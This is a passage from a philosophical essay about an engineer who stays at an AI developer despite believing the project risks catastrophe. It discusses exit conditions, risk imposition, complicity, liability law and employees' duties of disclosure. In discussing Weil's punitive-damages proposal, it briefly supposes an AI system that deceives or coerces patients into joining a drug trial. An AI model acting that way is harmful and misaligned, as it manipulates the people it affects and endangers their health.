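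The evidence is more relevant to someone who stays in her job than to someone like Rotblat, who left first. If the engineer volunteers on Sunday and goes back to the project on Monday, her good deed comes before a risky one, and her colleagues may know about it. On Radzik's account, her counter-work gives people no reason to trust her unless they see it, but the experiments found licensing only when people were being watched. A good reputation may make it easier for her to approve a doubtful test without anyone objecting. So when she asks a colleague whether her work on the project is still justified, she should choose one who doesn't know how she spends her Sundays.

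## The duty to avoid future dilemmas, and exit conditions set in advance

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that everyone has a duty to live, and to organize institutions, so that moral conflicts arise less often. For example, if the driver asks the farmer for a key to his gate, she can save the next injured cyclist without breaking the fence. For the engineer, part of this duty is deciding in advance what would make her leave.

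### Marcus's card game

Marcus wanted to show that a moral code can lead to real dilemmas without contradicting itself. She compared such a code to a silly card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low ones. If a red ace comes up against a black two, the players can't apply both rules. But with a lucky deal, they can follow both rules through the whole pack.

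She defined consistency for moral rules in the same way. A set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people could obey all of them whatever happened there. "Always wear a hat" and "never wear a hat" are inconsistent because people couldn't obey both in any world. "Keep your appointments" and "look after your sick child" are consistent because there is a possible world in which no child ever falls ill on the day of an appointment.

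The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't help someone who actually faces a conflict. A criminal defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court, which includes telling the judge if her client commits perjury. She could do both if clients never lied under oath, but that doesn't help her decide what to do once her client has lied.

That is true, but Marcus's point is more useful to the lawyer before the trial. The conflict depends on facts as well as rules, and she can change some of the facts. At their first meeting, for example, she can warn the client that she will tell the court if he lies. But he may then tell her less than she needs to know to defend him.

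Consistency alone doesn't give her a duty to do this, any more than it gives the card players a duty to stack the pack. Establishing that duty takes a longer argument.

1. In a dilemma, a person leaves someone's claim unmet whatever she does.
2. She has a reason not to leave people's claims unmet.
3. Whether she ends up in a dilemma depends partly on what she and other people did earlier.
4. So she has a reason to act earlier in ways that make a dilemma less likely.

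Marcus called her principle "second-order" because it concerns how a person's other duties fit together. Writing O for "ought to", we should try to make it true that

if O(A) and O(B), then we can do both A and B.

Many opponents of dilemmas think that anyone who ought to do each of two things can do both, because this follows from agglomeration together with "ought" implies "can". Marcus treated it as something to aim at, and added that in this one case "ought" does not imply "can", since nobody can prevent every conflict.

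Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, suggests a third attitude. Kant thought scientists must assume that their knowledge can form a unified whole, although they can't prove it. Cholbi thinks people deciding what to do must similarly assume that every apparent dilemma has a solution, whether or not it does. This is good advice for someone facing a conflict, because it keeps her looking for a way out. Marcus's principle applies before the conflict arises, and a person could accept both.

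The argument also doesn't require a strict dilemma. The driver had no doubt about what to do, but she still left the farmer's claim unmet if Eggert is right. A consequentialist would deny that the farmer had any claim left, but would still prefer an unbroken fence and so also has a reason to get the key.

### The doctor with two patients

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan (1983) disagrees with Marcus's view that people in dilemmas are guilty whatever they do. She takes up Marcus's case of a doctor who can save only one of two patients who need him equally. On Marcus's view, the doctor ought to save each of them, so he is guilty even though he saves as many as he can, which Greenspan finds implausible.

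Greenspan thinks Marcus makes two mistakes. The first is counting every case with considerations on both sides as a dilemma, even when the right choice is clear. In Plato's case of the borrowed weapon, for example, it would be unreasonable for the borrower to feel guilty. The second concerns conflicts that really are even, where Marcus thinks the doctor is subject to two opposing recommendations. Greenspan replies that the doctor has two obligations, in the sense of commitments, and that neither is a final verdict on what to do. When the reasons behind them are equally strong, there is no particular moral recommendation for him to follow.

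Greenspan reserves guilt for cases like Sophie's, in which every option is seriously wrong and no choice is permissible. According to the PhilArchive summary of her paper, someone whose obligations merely conflict has an overriding obligation to choose, and once he has chosen, he does nothing wrong by neglecting the other obligation.

She seems right about the doctor. This doesn't refute the second-order duty, but it does affect the reason for it. The duty should rest on the claims of the people who lose out, not on the guilt of the person who has to choose. If the point of avoiding conflicts were to avoid guilt, the doctor could keep a clear conscience by refusing to work nights, and both patients would die. Concern for the patient who dies leads to the much better conclusion that the hospital should have a second doctor on duty.

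The hospital example also shows that the duty often falls on a group. In *Moral dilemmas, collective responsibility, and moral progress*, Marino (2001) defends an account like Marcus's against the objection that it makes us blame people who have done their best, and stresses collective responsibility. If managers left one doctor on duty to save money, they have more to answer for than he does. Similarly, the engineer can't reorganize the AI industry. Most of the duty to make choices like hers rarer belongs to companies and governments, and her share may be little more than working for binding rules, as she promised her town she would.

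### Promises, children and public office

Taken literally, a duty to minimize conflicts is absurd. Someone with *n* commitments has

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs of commitments that could conflict. With two commitments there is one pair, and with ten there are 45. If each pair has a 1 in 100 chance of conflicting in a given year, the first person can expect 0.01 conflicts and the second 0.45. The safest number of commitments is therefore one or none. A person who took this seriously would make no promises, have no children and never run for office.

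Even if the duty is only pro tanto and the value of having children easily outweighs it, it still implies that a couple has some moral reason not to have a second child, because the children's school concerts might one day fall on the same evening. It is hard to believe that they have even a weak one.

A better reply is to limit the duty to grave conflicts. The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Lisa Tessman separates negotiable moral requirements from non-negotiable ones. Another good can make up for failing to meet a negotiable requirement, as an outing might make up for a missed concert. Failing to meet a non-negotiable requirement imposes a burden that nobody should have to bear. The duty would then apply to people who know that a commitment could lead them to fail a non-negotiable requirement, but not to most parents of two children.

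The most defensible version of the duty, then, is roughly that if someone takes on or keeps a commitment that could foreseeably force her to seriously wrong or endanger another person, she has a pro tanto duty to take reasonable steps to make that less likely. She need not give up whatever makes the commitment worthwhile. But a step doesn't count if it only leaves somebody else with the same conflict.

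This version leaves most promises alone, although it still makes sense to say "I'll be there unless my daughter is ill". Under it, Walzer's candidate can still enter politics, but once elected he should support sealed bids for school contracts, so that ward bosses have nothing to trade. In Margaret Edson's play *Wit*, Dr Kelekian is a cancer specialist, a researcher and a teacher of young doctors. The encyclopedia suggests that these roles together lead him to treat his patient, Vivian Bearing, in ways that seem wrong. He doesn't have to give up research, but his hospital could let a doctor with no stake in the study decide when her treatment should stop.

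The duty to avoid future dilemmas doesn't by itself require the engineer to quit, because resigning would leave the same conflict to her replacement, who would handle it slightly worse.

Someone who neglects this duty still has the duties that come later. Some philosophers treat a dilemma as less troubling when the person brought it on herself, for instance by making two promises she knew she couldn't keep together. Thomas Hill points out that she still has to decide what to do now. The same goes for an engineer who should have thought about leaving before she took the job and didn't.

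### The right to stay away

In his essay on dirty hands, Walzer suggests that most of us probably have a right to avoid, if we can, positions in which we might be forced to do terrible things. He compares it to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. Good people will be slow to give it up, but they sometimes have reason to, and one reason may be the good they hope to do in politics. Politicians often say they have no right to keep their hands clean, and Walzer thinks this may be true of them.

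A right to avoid such positions means that other people have no complaint against someone who turns the job down, but it doesn't give her a duty to turn it down. If the engineer had refused the company's offer, the risk of catastrophe would have been 0.1 percentage points higher, and on Walzer's view the public probably could not have blamed her. That is a lot to accept if the catastrophe would kill a million people, since her refusal would then add 1,000 expected deaths. Walzer says only "probably", and the right may well weaken as the stakes rise. But it also seems wrong to tell someone that, because she would be careful, she must help build a machine she considers dangerous.

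It is less clear what remains of the engineer's right, because she took the job. Walzer says a candidate who wanted clean hands should have stayed at home. He argues that by running, the candidate made a commitment to everyone who thinks the election important that he would do what winning requires, within rational limits. The engineer has made no comparable commitment to the public. Her commitments to her employer and colleagues are easier to limit, and she is freer to leave than the candidate is to lose on purpose. She would be less free if she had told her neighbours that she was staying to protect them, because they might have come to rely on her.

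Walzer also imagines a politician who is sure he can stop short of the most brutal uses of power, and remarks that this certainty is tested very quickly. The engineer may be just as sure that she would leave in time.

### What an exit condition contains

Suppose the company later decides to rush out a model without testing it properly. The engineer's colleagues are counting on her to finish her part, and the people in her town have a claim that she stop helping. She can address this conflict now, much like the parent who says "unless my daughter is ill". She can tell her team in January that she will leave if the company skips the tests. Then, if it does, she breaks no promise to them by leaving. The burden on her is small and the danger is grave, so the restricted duty requires her to tell them. She might write the following.

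> If the company starts training a new model before outside testers have reported on the last one, or if the testers put the chance of a catastrophe at 2.5% or higher, I'll stop all training work that day and leave within a month. I'll also leave if my managers overrule me on three serious faults in a row. My manager and Maria, who used to work here, have copies of this. I won't change it before I review it on 1 March.

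She could instead have promised herself that she would quit if she ever thought she was doing more harm than good. She may be sincere, but nobody else could tell when that condition had been met, and she might not notice either.

The written version has triggers that everyone on her team can observe, such as whether the testers have reported. But a trigger that is easy to observe can be a poor measure of danger, because the company could obtain a hasty and useless report just in time. The testers' estimate is closer to what she cares about but vaguer and easier to dispute, so she is wise to use both. The condition about being overruled has a different purpose. If her managers ignore the faults she catches, she has lost her reason for staying even if the danger hasn't grown.

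She also says what she will do and by when. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways to respond when an organization gets worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints often carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. But those who care most about quality are often the first to go, and then nobody is left to complain. So the engineer has a reason not to resign over every problem. She might formally object to one late report and resign only after a second.

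Somebody besides the engineer has to know about her exit condition. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster described binding oneself as making one decision now to make another more likely later, by setting something in motion in the outside world. A private resolution doesn't do that. The engineer's manager should know, because a threat to leave can't influence a company that hasn't heard it. Maria should know because she has no salary to lose and no deadline to meet. Walzer thinks that politicians have, or pretend to have, a confidence in their own judgment that other people rightly find presumptuous, and that they take chances that endanger the rest of us. Much the same is true of the engineer, which is a good reason not to leave the whole matter to her.

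The review date lets her correct the condition if, for example, the testers go out of business or a better measure of danger becomes available. Without a date, she would either be stuck with an outdated condition or feel free to revise it whenever it was about to apply.

### Ten small rises

Suppose the engineer begins when the risk is 2.0 percent and decides to leave if it rises by 0.5 percentage points. The risk rises ten times, by 0.2 points each time. One month the company shortens a test, and another month it trains a slightly larger model. She could compare each new figure with the one before it or with the figure she started from.

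| Number of rises | Risk | Increase since the last figure | Increase since she started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If she compares each figure with the previous one, she never leaves, because no single rise comes near 0.5 points. She is still in the job when the risk has doubled, and she has never broken her resolution. If she instead compares each figure with her starting point, she leaves at the third rise.

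Reviewing her exit condition can bring the problem back. If she reviews it after every two rises and each time takes the current risk as her new starting point, she never sees an increase of more than 0.4 points. She can use the review to improve how she measures the danger, but she shouldn't raise the starting figure.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a more extreme version in 1990. A man wears a device that gives him a tiny electric current. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can hardly feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money always looks sensible, and he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to the start. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though going one step further will look attractive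 when he reaches it. The engineer's position is easier in one respect, since she could detect each rise if she looked, but her colleagues may have a decent argument for every one.

Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe to a fifth of a percentage point, so the engineer should also set a baseline for things she can count. If twenty people work on safety when she joins and the company loses one each month, she could decide to leave when fewer than fifteen remain.

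### When staying still looks best

One might object that exit conditions are pointless for someone like the engineer, because her reason for staying will still apply when they are met. If the risk reaches 2.5 in 100 with her and would be 2.6 without her, she still reduces it by 0.1 percentage points, as she did before. Hirschman saw that this reasoning can trap people in an organization that produces a public evil. As the organization gets worse, they may feel more and more strongly that they must stay to prevent the worst, so leaving becomes harder the longer they put it off.

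Part of the answer is that some triggers do remove her reason for staying. If her managers have overruled her three times, she probably isn't reducing the risk by 0.1 points any more. But this doesn't cover cases where the project has become more dangerous and she is as useful as ever.

In that case the condition may still have done some good before the trigger came. Suppose the company would like to skip the outside tests, which would raise the risk from 2.0 to 2.5 in 100, or to 2.6 if the engineer also left. If everyone knows she will stay regardless, the company skips them and the risk is 2.5. If she has said that she will leave, and there is a chance *q* that this makes the company keep the tests, the risk in percentage points is

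2.0*q* + 2.6(1 − *q*) = 2.6 − 0.6*q*.

This is lower than 2.5 when *q* is above 1/6. With an even chance of success, it is 2.3. One engineer may not have a 1 in 6 chance of changing a large company's plans, but twenty engineers with the same condition might. So she has good reason to agree on a condition with her colleagues. If she can't, the threat alone may not justify setting one.

The threat may also fail. If the company skips the tests anyway, her leaving makes the risk 2.6 when it could have been 2.5. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a threat often works only if the other side believes you will carry it out even when you would then rather not. If she stays after all, managers will take the next engineer's threat less seriously. That is a reason to leave, but it may be a small one if the company will never train another model.

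A second objection is that binding oneself in this way is irrational. If staying looks best to her when the trigger comes, then leaving means doing what she believes is worse. In a 1984 essay on self-command, Schelling described people who had good reason to bind themselves anyway. A clinic in Denver let patients addicted to cocaine write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. One patient, a doctor, addressed his letter to the state medical board. The clinic would mail it if a random test showed that he had used cocaine again.

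The doctor knows that a later wish for cocaine will come from his addiction and not from learning anything new about its merits. The engineer can't dismiss her later judgment so easily, because by October she may know things she didn't know in January. But she will also have had nine more months of salary and friendship with her colleagues, which could affect her judgment even though they aren't evidence about the danger.

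Suppose that if she stays after the trigger, she lowers the risk by 0.2 points if she is as useful as she hopes, but raises it by 0.3 points if she mainly helps the company move faster. If *p* is the chance that she is useful, the expected change in risk from staying is

0.3(1 − *p*) − 0.2*p* = 0.3 − 0.5*p*.

Staying lowers the risk only if *p* is more than 0.6. In January she thinks that if the trigger came, *p* would be about 0.4, so staying would raise the risk by 0.1 points. In October the trigger comes and she feels 90 per cent sure that she is useful. If she is right to be that sure, staying would lower the risk by 0.15 points.

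Whether she should trust the January estimate or the October one depends on why it changed. If she has since found several serious faults that everyone else missed, and the company fixed them, the October estimate is better. But if she has found none, and is more confident because people she likes keep telling her how much they need her, she should trust the January estimate. She may not be able to tell these cases apart on her own. So she should write down in January what evidence would justify staying past the trigger, and let Maria decide in October whether that evidence exists. If it does, she can stay without breaking her word, because the exception was part of the condition from the start.

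This is looser than the arrangement at the clinic, but it can still go wrong. Maria knows less about the project than the engineer does, so she might tell the engineer to leave just when her work is most useful. If that seems likely, the engineer should choose someone better informed, preferably someone who wouldn't have to find her replacement.

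## What is owed for a share in a risky project

The engineer's exit condition doesn't settle what she owes for the months she stays. Her case differs from the driver's broken fence because the danger she helps create may never hurt anyone, thousands of other people contribute to it, and nobody could repair the worst outcome.

### Danger before anyone is hurt

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. The sleeper has suffered no harm, but if he knew, he would surely say that the man had wronged him. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, has a simple explanation, which he calls the Risk Thesis. People have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and whoever pulls the trigger infringes it whether or not the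 gun goes off.

One objection is that nearly everything people do endangers somebody. McCarthy answers that a person may infringe a right if the good she does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 1 in 10 chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad as a one-unit harm that is sure to happen. A Sunday drive might give Jones, who lives beside the road, a 1 in a million chance of dying, which is so small a burden that a little pleasure outweighs it.

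McCarthy rejects the seemingly simpler view that only high risks infringe rights. Suppose a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each have a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold for a high risk lies between those two figures, he infringes a right by using the pond but none by using the river, although the river brings one expected death and the pond only 0.00001. McCarthy would instead count using the river as a million small infringements, while admitting that nobody has a complete theory of how rights add up.

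Smith thinks the Risk Thesis makes rights too easy to override. When a man makes toast, there is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills his neighbour. If the thesis is true, he infringes his neighbour's right every morning, and his wish for toast is enough to justify it. The thesis also doesn't easily explain why Russian roulette is so much worse than making toast, even when the man picks his gun from a hundred thousand revolvers and only one is loaded. McCarthy answers that the man with the gun intends to impose the risk. But if the man's toaster is broken and he pulls the trigger only because someone has offered him a slice of toast to do it, he is hardly any better, even though all he wants is the toast.

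Smith's own proposal is that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything abnormal happening. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so the sleeper's death would need no special explanation. A fatal fire from making toast would need one, such as a gas leak or faulty wiring.

This dispute matters less in the engineer's case, because McCarthy and anyone with a sensible threshold would agree that a project with a 2 in 100 chance of catastrophe is an infringement. Those are the odds of Russian roulette with a fifty-chamber gun. Smith's view is harder to apply. If a company builds a system whose behaviour it can't predict, and the system does something terrible, that is not much like a freak kitchen fire. But someone who believes that several independent safeguards would all have to fail first could reasonably disagree.

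If the project already infringes people's rights, some duties apply now. McCarthy thinks that someone about to infringe a right should normally ask its holder for consent, even when she may proceed without it, unless asking would be unduly onerous. A company can't ask eight billion people for consent, but it can warn them, which is much easier and gives them a chance to object. It must also take precautions, because a good result justifies only as much risk as it requires. If a week of testing would halve the danger, only the value of finishing a week earlier can justify skipping the tests.

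Compensation is more complicated, since it would be absurd to send Jones a cheque after every Sunday drive. McCarthy points out that one can compensate someone for a 1 in 10 risk of losing $100 either by giving him $10 now or by guaranteeing him $100 if he suffers the loss. The guarantee makes up for the risk completely, apart from any fear he feels. It is also easier to administer, because nobody has to calculate the probability and most people never need to be paid.

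But a guarantee is worthless if the person who gives it can't honour it. If the motorist has no money and no insurance, Jones bears the risk. So anyone who relies on McCarthy's guarantee should be able to prove, before she endangers people, that she could pay them.

### One of five thousand

McCarthy's account works best for a single act by one person. The engineer's presence lowers everyone's risk, so on its own it may infringe no one's right. If she owes the public anything, it is probably because of what she and her colleagues do together.

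In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold that a person who knowingly contributes to someone else's wrongdoing is complicit in it, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her contribution, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also come very close to the idea of a moral remainder, because they think complicity can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

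*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, lists finer distinctions. Firing the rifle in an assassination is closer to the harm than procuring it. Contributions also differ in whether they can be reversed, and in whether the contributor made the plan, took it up eagerly, accepted it, or merely complied. The engineer accepted a plan that her company's executives made. If she signs off on a model's release, she is closer to any catastrophe than a colleague who prepared its training data two years earlier. She can withdraw her code before the company uses it, but she can't recall a model that strangers have copied.

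This analysis assumes that someone else is doing wrong. If the company is justified in going ahead, perhaps because its rivals would be more reckless, there is no wrongdoing for her to be complicit in. The analysis fits her best if the company ought to stop but she is still right to stay.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz gives less weight to how much each person contributes. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many bombers that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, none of the airmen would be accountable for the destruction. Kutz holds each of them accountable for the raid because each intended to do his part in it. A shared intention in this sense doesn't require everyone to want the result. The engineer hopes there will be no catastrophe,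 but she intends to do her part in building the model.

Numbers make the disagreement plainer. The engineer's estimate that she lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is generous for one employee, so suppose that she is one of 5,000 staff and lowers it by only 0.001 points. Suppose also that the project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The project as a whole then carries

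0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths.

An equal share for each member of staff is

80,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 16,000 expected deaths,

while the difference she makes by staying is

0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 fewer expected deaths.

To turn these figures into debts, put an arbitrary price of $10 million on each expected death.

| Measure of her part | Expected deaths | Debt |
|---|---|---|
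| The difference she makes | 80,000 fewer | Nothing |
| An equal share | 16,000 | $160 billion |
| The whole project | 80 million | $800 trillion |

Her decision whether to stay should depend on the difference she makes. But that difference has a serious defect as a measure of what she owes, because all her colleagues could claim the same credit. If each of the 5,000 lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points compared with a replacement, their credits add up to 400 million expected deaths prevented, on a project that carries 80 million. Nobody would then owe anything for the project. She would also get more credit the more careless her replacement would be. And if she mainly helps the company move faster, the 80,000 expected deaths she is credited with preventing could be deaths she adds.

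An equal share does require somebody to pay, but it treats the chief scientist and the receptionist alike. The share also falls to 8,000 if the company hires another 5,000 people to do nothing, even though this makes nobody safer. Investors and suppliers have no share, and someone who makes the project safer has the same share as someone who makes it more dangerous.

Holding each person accountable for the whole project keeps individual debts from becoming negligible when so many people take part. But if each of the 5,000 employees owed compensation for 80 million expected deaths, together they would owe it for 400 billion, fifty times the number of people alive. So this approach makes no sense for compensation. It makes better sense for acknowledgment, because one employee's admission doesn't reduce what the others have to admit. Each can admit to helping create the whole 1 per cent risk,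 not just a five-thousandth of it.

One might object that the engineer doesn't owe even that, because she leaves everyone safer than they would otherwise be, whereas the driver broke a fence that would have stayed up. This is a good reason not to demand money from her, and it weakens any complaint against her in particular. But it doesn't explain why people should hear nothing from someone who willingly helps endanger them and is paid for it.

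Weighting each person's share of financial compensation by Lepora and Goodin's factors would be fairer than dividing it equally, but hardly any employee could pay their share. In *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate*, Karhu argues that some perpetrators need not pay full compensation because it would burden them disproportionately. If that can be true of wrongdoers, it should also be true of an engineer who was right to stay. The company should pay most of the compensation because it made the plan and expects most of the profit.

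### Harm that nobody can repair

The company may not be able to pay either. If a man wrongfully breaks someone's finger, he owes the victim compensation for medical bills, pain and lost wages. If he kills the victim instead, he can't compensate him, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So he seems to reduce what he owes by doing something far worse. The philosopher Saul Smilansky concluded that this is a real paradox.

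Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, tries to dissolve this problem with his Non-Compensable Harms Thesis. He argues that a person who wrongfully harms someone acquires a duty to make the world better, no matter who benefits, in proportion to whatever part of the harm he can't compensate the victim for. A killer, for example, might have to spend several years volunteering among the very poor, which would be too much to demand of most people.

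Karhu argues that the killer has both wronged his victim and made the world worse. Compensating a living victim repairs both. If the victim is dead, the killer can still do something about having made the world worse, but this doesn't turn a debt to the victim into a debt to the world.

An awkward consequence is that a rich murderer could seemingly make amends cheaply, since saving a life in a very poor country may cost only several thousand pounds. Karhu replies that the unfair distribution of wealth is to blame, and that ordinary compensation is also easier for the rich. Both points are true, but it is still hard to believe that a murderer who donates this sum has done all the good he must.

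The thesis covers only wrongful harm, and Karhu's reasoning doesn't extend easily to justified harm. The bystander who turns the trolley leaves the world better off, so she has no lost value to restore. The same is true of the engineer if her presence lowers the risk. Counter-work may still be worth doing, but she needs a different reason for it.

The thesis applies more naturally to a company that is wrong to go ahead, but it fails if the catastrophe is large enough. If everyone dies, nobody is left to do any good or to benefit from it. Smaller disasters can also exceed what ordinary compensation can cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether its system might kill even more.

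### Paying in advance

A company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe afterward has to pay something beforehand. Most countries already require motorists to do this by buying insurance before they drive. The United States has a larger version for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident.

Each operator of a large US reactor must buy the most insurance that private insurers offer, about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress has to decide what else to do for the victims. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Insurers paid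 about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

This provides the proof of ability to pay that McCarthy's guarantee requires, and it gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the limit leaves the worst part of the risk with the public. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. The American fund would cover less than a quarter of that, and would come to $2 each if divided among 8 billion people.

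In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way to charge companies for disasters that no fund could cover. He recommends strict liability for some harms from AI, so that victims would not have to prove that a company was careless. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. He would add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, whenever a small accident is a sign of a risk too large to insure.

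Weil's example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. Suppose the company's decision to train and use the system also carried a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. Weil would make it pay a millionth of the value of extinction. At $10 million a life, that is

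8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $80 billion.

He divides this among the people who sue with the formula

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*S* is one patient's punitive damages, and *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $80 billion. *C*ₚ is the patient's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that the company could pay for. *E*ₚ is how much the precautions that would have protected this patient would also have reduced the risk of extinction, and *E*ₐ is the average for all such injuries. If her own compensation is $1 million out of a total of $10 million, and the precautions against her injury would have reduced the risk of extinction by the average amount, she receives $8 billion in punitive damages. If they would have reduced it by only half the average, she receives $4 billion.

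This is a peculiar way to compensate people for risk, because one patient gets $8 billion for a $1 million injury and the billions of others the company endangered get nothing. That matters less if the purpose is to make the company careful, and a legislature could send most of the money to a public fund.

A deeper problem is that the company pays only if a small accident happens first. It could work hard to prevent embarrassing accidents while doing little to reduce the risk of extinction. Weil acknowledges this danger, which is why his formula gives more weight to injuries closely tied to the larger risk. He also accepts that the threat of damages would deter little if the worst disasters are likely to come without warning.

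Juries would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that they rely on expert tests of what a system can do and how it tends to behave, and choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person would have reached when the company made its decision. But if one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100 million, the total is $80 billion by the first estimate and $800 million by the second.

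For a project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the same arithmetic gives the $800 trillion in the table, which no company could pay. As a partial answer, Weil would also make companies buy liability insurance before they train or release a system, with more cover required for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer who expected such a bill would refuse to sell a policy, and the project would have to stop. Many of the people it endangers would welcome that, but it would be worse if a more reckless company in another country then took the lead. In an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that a leading company can't sensibly be held liable for the risks its rivals take to catch up.

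Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the basic problem that companies endanger outsiders without paying for it. He is probably right about the problem, but regulators can inspect companies before an accident happens.

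Weil's proposal is far from becoming law. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

In 2026 American politicians took more interest in the other half of his proposal, which would make it easier to sue. In March Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would expose developers to strict liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, published a model state bill with strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The institute argued that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company. Wu reported in October that Representative Lori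 Trahan wanted to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A week later Eastland reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do roughly the reverse. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A company would qualify only if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, does not list the bill among enacted laws on AI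 developers.

Publishing safety reports partly fulfils the duty to warn. But a company that supports such a bill asks people to bear a risk without the guarantee that would compensate them for it. If the engineer's employer supported one, her neighbours would have a stronger complaint against the company, and she could hardly tell them that it was ready to pay for the harm it might cause.

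## What employees of AI developers should acknowledge and disclose

The engineer can't compensate people for a catastrophe, but she can tell them what she knows about the danger of one. She could tell them what she does at the company and how risky she thinks the project is, report safety failures she has seen, or reveal that the company has departed from a policy it announced. Different people have a claim to each disclosure, and she has different reasons for withholding each one.

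### Her role and her view of the risk

Suppose a neighbour asks the engineer whether the AI her company is building is safe. She thinks there is a 2 in 100 chance of a catastrophe. If she answers that everyone at the company takes safety very seriously, her answer may be true, but he will think the AI is safer than she does. He is one of the people the project endangers, so she should tell him her estimate.

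It is less clear that the engineer has to seek him out. If every employee had to warn everyone in danger, a company's 5,000 employees would each have to give the same warning to 8 billion people. The company can warn the whole public at once, so that duty is mainly the company's. The engineer has to answer honestly when people ask, and correct any false impression she has helped to create, such as when the company puts her photograph in a brochure about its careful staff.

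An employee also owes her colleagues her estimate of the risk, because people in an office treat each other's calm as evidence of safety. If ten people in a meeting are worried but look relaxed, each may conclude that the other nine know something reassuring.

Outsiders can get a false picture too, if worried employees speak less often. Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers put the risk at 1 per cent and half put it at 20 per cent, so that the average is 10.5 per cent. If 40 of the calm researchers give interviews but only 5 of the worried ones do, the average among those who speak is

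(40 × 1 + 5 × 20) ÷ 45 ≈ 3.1 per cent.

Everyone interviewed has told the truth, but the public still thinks the staff are much less worried than they are. The company could correct this by surveying its researchers anonymously and publishing all the answers. A survey would also suit employees who don't want strangers to know where they work.

Confidentiality is a weak reason to hide the estimate, because the estimate is the engineer's own opinion. If her evidence is confidential, she can give the number and admit that she can't explain all of it. She has a better reason for silence if talking to a newspaper would make her managers stop listening to her, since she would then catch fewer faults. That might justify turning down an interview, but not misleading her neighbour. Her case for endangering him is that she is also protecting him, and he can't question it if he doesn't know there is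 a danger.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In his November 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a much fuller answer than most employees do. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, much of it studying the risks of AI, and was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

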